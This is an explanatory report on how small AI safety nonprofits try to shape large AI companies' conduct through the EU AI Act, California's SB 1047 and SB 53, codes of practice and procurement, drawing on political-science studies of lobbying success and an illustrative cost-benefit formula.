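# How small AI safety organizations use regulation and public procurement to influence large AI companies

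## Why might small organizations count for little in AI, and how could public rules change that?

A handful of very large or very well-funded companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Various nonprofits work on the risks of advanced AI, such as AI helping people develop biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping their operators' control. Many of these groups have a few dozen staff or fewer and cannot afford to build a frontier model. Some have turned to public policy instead. They propose laws, help write the technical documents that add detail to those laws, and argue over what governments should demand when they buy AI.

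Most of the evidence so far comes from the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into many products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. Small nonprofits contributed to all three, but there is real disagreement about how much they contributed and whether it changed anything at the companies.

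### The capital-scale objection

The main argument that small organizations cannot change the course of AI, the *capital-scale objection*, is that the people who can spend billions decide how frontier development goes.

As of October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's share was about $220 billion, Google's $195–205 billion, Microsoft's about $170 billion and Meta's $135–145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence) calculated from company filings that these four and Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and others, spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment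 in a single quarter, or roughly $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of a $10 million nonprofit budget in about six minutes.

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, though IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that most of the money in the four largest budgets is for AI. The same five companies have also made commitments far into the future, disclosing more than $3 trillion in coming leases and purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which warns that the commitments are hard to compare because the companies report them in different ways.

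Small organizations may have little influence on AI because the companies that pay for the computing power decide which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them. A good safety technique is easy to copy and can spread without funding, but an outsider's research takes effect only if one of these companies chooses to use it. If using it delays a company by a few months, that company must compete with rivals that have similar budgets and have not accepted the same delay.

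OpenAI's history shows how much capital it takes to stay at the frontier of AI. *Our structure* records that OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it scale. In a later letter, OpenAI put the cost of making its services broadly available at hundreds of billions of dollars now and possibly trillions eventually, and admitted that it had not expected this when it started. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* also cites the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing. A company that wants more freedom to raise money has a motive to stress how much it needs, but the spending figures broadly support the claim. If a nonprofit with a public-spirited mission had to become a capital-raising business to stay at the frontier, an organization with a dozen people and no data center will not succeed by trying to compete there.

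The points above concern only steering AI by building it. They would rule out any influence by small groups only if the builders alone set the terms for building it. In other industries, companies clearly don't set all the terms themselves. Drug companies, for example, outspend every patient group but still run the trials required by law.

### Replaceability is a different problem

*Replaceability* is the possibility that someone else would have brought about the same result, which would make the actor's own contribution small. The stock example comes from *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), a post by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but if she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it. Her *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and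 what would have happened without her, is therefore less than 100 lives saved.

An organization's budget does not determine whether it changes an outcome. A nonprofit that spends a billion dollars campaigning for a bill has no counterfactual effect if the legislature would have passed the bill anyway. Three people with almost no budget make a difference if they get a statute to include a clause that nobody else had thought to ask for. Answering the objection that small organizations have too little capital therefore does not answer the objection that they are replaceable.

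80,000 Hours wrote the post largely to limit its own earlier use of the replaceability argument, and its reasons apply fairly well to lobbying. Replaceability makes a group's true effect smaller than it looks, but by an unknown amount, and half of a large effect is still large. Sometimes no substitute exists, or the substitute does the job worse. Another group might have asked for a weaker clause, or asked a year too late. 80,000 Hours also accepts that advocacy on neglected subjects is hard to replace, since a journalist who covers what others ignore writes stories that very likely no one else would write. By that reasoning, the first group to raise a risk with legislators matters more than the tenth, and a group's contribution should shrink as others join its field.

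### From a proposal to a company's conduct

One proposed way for small organizations to influence large AI companies without much capital is to work through government. A group gives lawmakers or officials something they lack, such as draft text, technical knowledge or a detailed account of what could go wrong. A legislature or agency adopts it, usually after changing it. The resulting rule applies to every company above some threshold, and the companies change what they do because they may otherwise face fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

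Once a clause becomes law, it binds a trillion-dollar company just as tightly whether three people or a rival of the same size drafted it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that most duties in SB 53 fall on a developer that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. That test does not depend on who proposed the law. The law also helps a company that had been alone in being scrupulous, because the competitors that the law covers now have the same duties.

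A group need not bring a finished draft. After the 2024 veto Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and the text of SB 53 states that it draws on the report's principles. (Singer was one of the report's lead writers, which is worth knowing when he and Phillips-Robins assess the law.)

Small organizations depend on officials to turn their proposals into rules. Officials can ignore a proposal or rewrite it until little of it is left, and the large AI companies can lobby the same officials with far more money.

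### Why one jurisdiction can reach companies worldwide

According to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies to any company whose AI systems or outputs people use in the EU, wherever the company is based. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this explicit legal reach from the other things people call the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the spread of EU standards beyond the EU. EU law lets companies choose whether to follow the same rules in products for users elsewhere.

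*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes when a company would choose to offer its EU-compliant product worldwide. The EU market must be too large to abandon, and the EU's rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The regulator needs enough skill to write rules that firms can follow. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or slightly worse. Finally, keeping two versions must cost more than applying the strict rules everywhere. That cost is highest when the versions diverge early in development, because the company then has to maintain two technical systems.

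Privacy law is the precedent for EU rules spreading abroad. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, multinational firms more often than not found it more efficient to adopt one GDPR-style standard than to manage different privacy rules in different countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Siegmann and Anderljung thought something similar could happen with large general-purpose models, whose developers would want the products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They also concluded that helping to shape EU rules is worth more if those rules spread, which matters to a small organization.

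But they made that forecast two years before the Act became law, when it was still a proposal. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful. He argues that the risks of AI are much less clearly defined than those of data protection, that a few large companies may not come to dominate the AI market as they did the internet economy, and that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to be a finished world standard. He expects governments to borrow from one another instead, with the EU as one influence among several. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* also predicts a limited Brussels effect. Crum concedes that in 2025 it was too early to test any of this against results.

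European rules probably affect a company's conduct outside Europe more when they apply to the model itself than when they apply to the product. A company can limit a label or a disabled feature to European users at little cost. But if it trains a model once and sells it everywhere, it cannot easily limit the model's risk assessment to Europe, or the security around the single set of files that contains the model.

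The heavy spending behind the capital-scale objection may even give public rules more influence over large AI companies. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Of the five biggest spenders, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending from operating cash. Companies in that position need customers, so leaving a market of some 450 million people in protest would be expensive.

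California has influence mainly because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there. Singer and Phillips-Robins count it as one of the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. The other is the US federal government, which had largely declined to act when they wrote. They leave out the EU, so they evidently give more weight to power over where a company is based than to power over where it sells. That view has some merit, because SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, while a rule that depends on market access has less force over a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Moving its headquarters would not fully free a company from California's rules, since developers must also publish information whenever they release a new frontier model in the state.

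SB 53's worldwide reach has limits. In October 2025, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the law's computing threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

### Four points of entry

A small organization can come into the process in several places, which call for different skills.

Drafting a statute offers small organizations the most influence, because a statute can create new duties. California is unusually open to this, since an outside organization can act as a *bill sponsor*, which proposes a bill, helps to draft it and campaigns for it. The legislator who carries the bill is called its *author*. The drawback is that the process is public, so companies with something to lose will oppose the bill.

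The detailed rules come after the statute and draw less attention. The AI Act leaves a great deal open, and for general-purpose models a separate document, the Code of Practice, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment. A few people who understand model testing can have a disproportionate influence on that discussion, although they cannot add duties that the statute lacks.

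As a customer, a public agency can decline to buy a model unless its maker has run certain tests. Such purchase conditions bind only the companies that want the contract.

Testing models for a company or a government gives a group no say over the rules, but it produces evidence that other people act on. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the part third-party evaluators played in testing a new frontier model, but it does not require developers to use such evaluators. A developer that dislikes a tester's findings can therefore stop working with that tester.

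Five organizations have worked on the European or Californian rules:

- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that dates from 2014, organized the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also lobbied on the AI Act in Brussels.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. It co-sponsored SB 1047.
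- Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth group that Sneha Revanur founded while she was in high school. It co-sponsored both California bills.
- Economic Security California Action campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power, and AI safety is a sideline for it. It too co-sponsored both bills.
- The Secure AI Project, the newest of the five, works on legislation about severe AI risks and co-sponsored SB 53.

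### What has to hold

For the policy route to answer the capital-scale objection in a given case, four things must be true of that case.

A clause that first appeared in a small organization's own proposal would be evidence that the organization made a difference. So would an official with no stake in the matter who says the idea came from the organization. Both are stronger evidence than taking part in discussions or claiming credit in a press release, neither of which shows influence. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without the organization.

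An earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits for some AI systems, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. It also set a much higher threshold than earlier drafts had for the incidents that companies must report.

Companies changed their conduct, but a company that already published its safety procedures changed little when the law began to require it, except that it can no longer legally stop. Penalties alone cannot change what companies do, because SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the five big spenders together spend in about 35 seconds.

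These first conditions multiply, so modest losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a group raised a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, that half of the provisions it cared about survived, and that companies changed their behavior on half of those. The expected gain would be 5 percent of what the group set out to achieve. That could still be a remarkable result for a few people up against budgets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but it falls far short of steering the industry.

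A new AI law is a gain for the group that proposed it only if retaliation doesn't cancel the benefit. Companies can pay for campaigns against the legislators who backed the law, or press for *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. They can also seek help from a friendly government. Crum reports that pressure from Washington, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation. If a state law provoked Congress into barring all state AI laws without replacing them, the group that proposed the state law would have left AI less regulated than before.

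## How often do small groups win against richer opponents in politics?

Money explains less of who wins at lobbying than most people expect. In a large American study, the side that spent more got what it wanted about half the time. In a European study, citizen groups made gains more often than businesses did. But research on the detailed rules that US agencies write found that only comments from business changed the final text.

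None of this research isolates organizations as small as the AI safety nonprofits. It compares whole coalitions, or it compares businesses with "citizen groups", some of them large, which campaign for causes unconnected to their members' jobs.

### The richer side in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in US federal politics. To choose the issues, they drew lobbying organizations at random from official disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on. The sample included obscure issues, such as what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities, and famous ones, such as trade with China. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue for about four years. They sorted the participants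 into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

The average business corporation in the sample reported about $1.05 million in lobbying spending, compared with about $178,000 for the average citizen group. Yet the side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on only 52 percent of the 64 issues where the comparison was possible. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

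The paper argues that if money bought influence, the split should be 80/20, or at least 60/40. But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is too large to exclude 60/40. There is good evidence that the richer side doesn't dominate, and much weaker evidence that it has no advantage.

One of the two main reasons they give for the even split is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, because a company with money wants allies whom the public trusts. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association faced ACT UP, an activist group that said it had no paid staff. ACT UP had many allies and the trade association had few, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than the two organizations.

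The other reason is that companies spend more when they think they might lose, and their opponents do the same. This makes money look less useful than it is, because more of it goes to contests that are harder to win.

The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Change happened in five of the 12 cases where the side seeking it was much richer, and the side defending existing policy won six of the seven cases where it was much richer. A dispute between a few safety nonprofits and the largest technology companies could easily fall into the second group, unless the nonprofits find wealthy or numerous allies. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a better guide to AI disputes than the 50/50 average.

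### Campaign contributions

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder took up his question in *Why is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), using data from the 2000 elections. Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defense firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, or roughly $1 for every $10,000 of the about $134 billion in goods and services the government bought from defense contractors.

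If donations bought policy at that price, companies would have given far more than they did. About 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), the type of fund through which an organization gives to candidates. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, although the law allowed $10,000 per candidate over two years. The authors conclude that most donors give because they want to take part, which makes their giving a kind of consumption rather than an investment in a result. The working-paper version, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, reports that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

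Their article cites a counterexample. By one estimate, the US sugar subsidy would have lost a 1985 vote by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions, but it survived by 267 to 146. The industry contributed $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. The article accepts that a market for policy may exist in certain niches.

This work suggests that donations to candidates won't by themselves decide an AI bill, but that should reassure AI safety groups only modestly. Interest groups spend less on donations than on lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues put federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year and interest groups' campaign contributions at about $500 million per two-year election cycle. The data are also a poor guide to the campaigns that AI laws have since provoked, because they predate super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

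### Defending the status quo

In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, whether a group was defending or trying to change existing policy predicted its success better than its money did. After four years, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. One failed proposal would have repealed a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed repeal, nobody organized against it, and the House passed it with two votes against. The Senate ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that had made repeal affordable was gone.

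Extra resources somewhat helped both defenders of existing policy and challengers. When a defender moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, its estimated chance of success after two years rose from 76 to 94 percent. For a challenger, the same move raised the estimated chance of at least a modest change from 17 to 32 percent. A well-resourced challenger was still far more likely to fail than a poorly resourced defender.

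The White House's position mattered more than either. When the administration pushed for change, the chance that defenders kept the existing policy fell from 88 to 29 percent. Money cannot easily replace such an ally. In California, the nearest equivalent is the governor, who can veto bills, as Newsom did in 2024.

*Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) reports that the groups policy historians credit with significant policy changes are often advocacy groups, although business groups are much more numerous. But these historians mostly write about changes that happened, so they rarely cover cases where a company quietly prevented a law from being written.

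In the EU the status quo protects business much less. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission, the EU's executive, made between 2008 and 2010. The paper argues that the Commission, which drafts the laws, wants a steady flow of them and proposes one only when it expects to succeed. Of 125 proposals introduced in 2008 under the EU's ordinary procedure, 108 had become law when the paper was written and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Businesses usually preferred less regulation, so they were on the defensive once a proposal appeared.

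The authors asked Commission officials to place each interest group on a scale from 0 to 100 for each of 112 disputed issues. The officials also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", which is what would have applied if the law had failed. The success score is

success = |x − RP| − |x − O|

where x is the group's preferred position, RP the reversion point and O the outcome. One dispute was about limits on tire noise. The manufacturers wanted no tightening (0), which was also the reversion point, environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the outcome was at about 75. The environmental groups score |100 − 0| − |100 − 75| = 75. The manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75.

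The data covered 1,043 appearances by interest groups and other outside parties, 651 of them by business. Citizen groups gained ground 65 percent of the time and lost it 12 percent, while businesses gained ground 39 percent of the time and lost it 44 percent. The average score was about 25 for citizen groups and −2 for business.

A company that wants no new law can never score above zero on this measure, and about a third of the business positions were of that kind, although the pattern was the same after excluding all groups with that position. The final law also tended to be closer to what businesses wanted than to what citizen groups wanted. Citizen groups moved the law in their direction, but they did not get most of what they asked for.

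The paper also stresses that a group can succeed without having influence. If the Commission already wanted stricter limits, an environmental group would score well even if it had not lobbied, which is the replaceability problem again. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by the same researchers, claims more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests.

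The AI Act resembles the laws in this sample, since the Commission proposed it and many companies opposed parts of it. That should have helped groups that wanted regulation, but less so when they asked for a clause the Commission had not proposed, because they would have needed to find allies elsewhere. The citizen groups in the sample also had more staff on average than the business associations, so their record may not carry over to a nonprofit with two people in Brussels.

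### After the statute

Business does better after a law passes, when agencies write the regulations. A US federal agency normally publishes a draft regulation, invites written comments and then issues a final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final text of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the rules, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

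The White House budget office then reviews many of these rules, and lobbyists can try again to change them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed this way. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups did.

Dür and colleagues found something similar in the EU. The European Parliament decides most laws jointly with the member states' governments, but on some it only gives an opinion. Business scored about 24 on average where Parliament only gave an opinion and −3 where it had equal power. Citizen groups scored higher where Parliament had equal power, at 31 compared with 14. Business seems to do best when few officials decide, and an elected assembly gives opponents of business more people to persuade.

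This should worry small AI organizations that hope to work on technical detail, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more like agency rulemaking than a vote in Parliament. If the American pattern holds there, companies will probably win back in the code some of what they lost in the AI Act.

The pattern may be weaker for AI safety. Commission officials in the EU study rated the technical knowledge of the typical citizen group as high, the same as the typical business, so citizen groups don't inevitably lack expertise. A nonprofit whose main work is testing models may know more about some risks than the officials and many of the companies. It can also work with other groups. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar discussed her finding that US agencies change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions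 of different kinds of organization.

A small group that acts alone can go unnoticed. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, it received more than 8,700, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

### Attention and organized opposition

The evidence partly supports the common view that businesses win when an issue gets little public attention and lose when it gets a lot. In Dür and colleagues' data, businesses' average score fell from about 10 on issues with little conflict between interest groups to −9 on issues with a lot, while citizen groups' average rose from 16 to 28. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, businesses averaged about 8.

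*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) analyzed 1,444 interest group comments on 40 US agency rules and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence. An agency that expects questions from its legislature is less free to do what commenters ask.

The number of newspaper reports on an EU proposal did not predict who succeeded, although the sample mostly excluded proposals that the press ignored. In the American study, an issue's prominence had almost no correlation with whether policy changed. An organized opponent or an attentive legislature seems to hurt business more than headlines do.

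This fits 80,000 Hours' argument about neglected subjects, since a small organization may matter most where companies would otherwise be the only ones talking to officials. But the first group to make progress also tends to prompt its opponents to organize. Baumgartner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between the resources supporting a change and the resources opposing it.

### A formula for net leverage

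These studies measure whether a side got what it wanted. A donor deciding whether to fund a small organization needs to know what the organization added, what that was worth and what it cost. A simple formula puts the pieces together:

net leverage = (p × s × e × V − R) / B

- p is the change in the chance of adoption that the group caused.
- s is the share of the group's content that survived in the final rule.
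- e is the degree to which companies comply.
- V is the value, in money, of full compliance with everything the group asked for.
- R is the expected cost of retaliation, such as a campaign that leads to weaker rules elsewhere.
- B is the group's budget for the work.

A result above 1 means the work was worth more than it cost. R is outside the multiplication because companies may retaliate even if the bill fails or passes in a form too weak to achieve much.

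The Future of Life Institute reportedly declared EU lobbying spending of €446,619 a year, or about €1.34 million over three years. That sum also covers subjects other than general-purpose AI, so the institute spent less than this on lobbying over the general-purpose AI rules. Readers can check the current figure in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare such costs.

Every other number here is invented for illustration. If full compliance is worth €100 million and, as in the earlier illustration, s and e are both one half, each percentage point of p is worth €250,000.

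| Change in chance of adoption (p) | Cost of retaliation (R) | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | €0 | 3.7 |
| 20% | €2 million | 2.2 |
| 5% | €2 million | −0.6 |

With no retaliation, the institute would break even at a p of about 5.4 percent. With €2 million of expected retaliation, it would need a p of about 13.4 percent. Nobody has observed either p or the expected retaliation, so the same organization with the same budget could be an excellent investment, a slight waste or harmful.

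The research offers a rough check on p. In the American study, challengers whose coalition moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources had a 15-point better chance of change. A single nonprofit spending under half a million euros a year would rarely shift its coalition that far through resources alone, so a p of 20 points looks high unless the nonprofit contributed something unusual, such as a clause no one else would have written or a key official's support. Five points is more plausible, but the case would then be marginal even without retaliation.

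V, the value of full compliance, matters even more. If V is €1 billion, a p of 5 percent gives net leverage of 9.3 with no retaliation. If V is €10 million, even a p of 20 percent gives less than 0.4. People who agree on every fact about the lobbying can still disagree about whether it was worth funding, because they choose different values for V. Someone who thinks the rules could prevent a catastrophe will set it far above €1 billion, while someone who thinks companies would have taken the same precautions anyway will set it near zero.

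The terms also affect one another. A group can usually raise p by accepting a weaker text, which lowers s. Stricter enforcement raises e but gives companies more reason to retaliate.

Researchers can estimate s by comparing drafts with the final law, and e by checking what companies publish and do. They have much less evidence for p, V and R. Yackee (2010), reviewing *Lobbying and Policy Change*, observed that political scientists know surprisingly little about how much groups influence policy outcomes. Any precise figure for the return on AI lobbying is therefore probably based mostly on assumptions.

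## What did small groups contribute to the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

Small safety groups probably helped bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act before most politicians took an interest in it. But every Future of Life Institute request that was fully adopted also had a more powerful supporter, and the institute's most demanding requests failed. Small nonprofits contributed more directly to the Code of Practice, which fills in the Act's details, because some of their staff helped write it.

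### The first drafts

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software for choosing among job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while most other software would face few or none. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it fitted none of the categories.

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, early in the negotiations. At the time, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, so it wrote the compromise drafts. Three months after the paper came out, Slovenia added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems".

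Article 52a did close to the opposite of what the institute later requested, which makes it less likely that the institute raised the subject and the Slovenians responded, though those dates would fit. The article exempted a general-purpose system unless someone gave it a purpose that the Act covered, as Wang (2025) explains in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI in the EU*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that follows the rules from draft to draft. The duties would then fall on the company that put the system to a high-risk use, which might be far smaller than the developer.

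In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered replacement text:

- Article 3 defined a general-purpose system as one that performs widely applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, and has several intended and unintended purposes.
- Article 4a required developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give customers safety information and register their systems.
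- Article 4b required an independent body to check each system before it went on sale.
- Article 4c made a company that adapted a system for a high-risk use a provider too, alongside the original developer.

The institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products, and that a small European company building on an American model could not understand all the risks it was taking on. Part of this argument came from ALLAI, another responsible AI organization, which had warned that small firms might find it impossible to make someone else's model comply.

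France, which held the presidency next, reversed the Slovenian approach in June 2022. Its draft assumed that a general-purpose system might end up in high-risk uses, and it applied some of the high-risk requirements to the developer unless the developer's instructions ruled out every such use. The institute's paper, published a month earlier, may have influenced the draft, but the idea was evidently in circulation before then. According to Wang, a Google vice-president had spoken publicly in April against putting general-purpose models in the high-risk category.

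Companies spent the rest of 2022 attacking the French draft. Google told the Commission that some of the requirements were impractical or even impossible to meet. In November, 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to delete the section on general-purpose AI. The US government argued that developers had little control over what customers did with their models. The Czech draft of 25 November kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the Commission to decide the requirements later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes that delay to the lobbying. The observatory is a Brussels group that investigates and campaigns against corporate influence.

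### ChatGPT and Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Czech draft. The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

In March the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying AI systems as high-risk if they write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk. Companies hurried to lobby Parliament, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 67 meetings about AI between members and outside groups that month, more than in any other month of the year to October.

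Parliament's June 2023 position dropped the automatic high-risk label and the French escape clause. It introduced a category of "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

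Corporate Europe Observatory regards this text as a success for the companies, while Wang regards it as the strictest so far. They disagree because the observatory compares the text with the March proposal and Wang compares it with the Council's version. Wang's comparison is better, since the March proposal never became Parliament's position. A Stanford University study also found that most developers did not meet the text's requirements at the time, so complying would have required real changes.

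The Future of Life Institute liked most of Parliament's proposal. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked negotiators to keep the proposed duties but apply them to all general-purpose AI, without a separate class for foundation models. Otherwise, they argued, a developer could avoid the duties by not letting other companies build on its model.

They also asked for "know your customer" checks, in which a developer would find out how its business customers planned to use a model and cut off those who misused it. They repeated the institute's demand for independent assessment and asked for a new EU agency, the AI Office.

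### Three governments object

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled their differences in closed negotiations from June to December 2023. By October they were discussing a tiered system, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. In early November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, although France had written the Council's strictest draft 17 months earlier. Parliament's negotiators then walked out of the talks.

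The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that this meant no outside checks or penalties. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the whole Act. Time was also short, because Spain's presidency ended in December and Parliament faced elections the following June.

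ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, ran a public campaign against the exemption in November and December. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, also opposing the exemption.

The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

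The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. According to Wang, the Commission had suggested 10²⁶ on 20 November, and only GPT-4 was above the final figure at the time. Wang calls the lower number a further concession to industry, but a lower threshold catches more models. (He also describes it as a number of operations per second, when it is the total for the whole of training.)

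Small groups do not seem to have supplied this threshold, although it decides which companies have the extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's lists of recommendations do not include one. Microsoft suggested a threshold based on computing power in a paper of 13 October 2023, but it may have been following the negotiators' lead. Corporate Europe Observatory noticed that Microsoft's paper welcomed a focus on the most capable models four days before the press first reported the tiered plan, and concluded that the company had inside information.

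### Why the rules became weaker

Parliament resisted the largest American companies until June 2023, and six months later the EU dropped many of the strictest requirements. Wang attributes the change to two small European companies, which succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed.

The companies were Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. He tests three possible reasons for their success: better access to their governments, different arguments or tactics, and information that officials found more credible.

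There is good evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to senior officials. Mistral was only a few months old when it met the head of the Commission's digital department in July 2023, and its leaders attended a dinner with President Macron. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had favored stronger AI regulation as France's minister for digital affairs but opposed it after leaving office. Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government between June and November, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments on the Act.

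He rejects the explanation based on arguments and tactics. American and European companies both warned that strict rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness, and both made threats. OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU, and Mistral said the Act could kill it.

Wang thinks credibility probably mattered because governments saw the two start-ups as Europe's answer to American dominance. In a briefing for its meeting with Mistral, the Commission noted that 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. Wang admits that his evidence about the role of credibility is indirect and that he could not get all the documents he needed.

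The timing supports his account, since the three governments hardened their position after the start-ups gained access. In a news report on Parliament's final vote, Huang similarly wrote that the EU had loosened the rules after pushback from France, Germany and Italy on behalf of such companies. But a government that wants a national AI champion may oppose strict rules without being lobbied, so it is also uncertain how much Mistral changed the outcome.

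Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) thinks the start-ups and the American companies worked together to capture the process. It points to their ties in *Byte by byte*. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was a major investor. The observatory also documents how much access large companies had of their own:

- Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, and civil society had about one in ten.
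- Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. (The observatory later gave industry's share as 78 percent, not the 87 percent these figures imply.)
- Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their offices, only two fewer than all civil society organizations together.
- Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of clauses.

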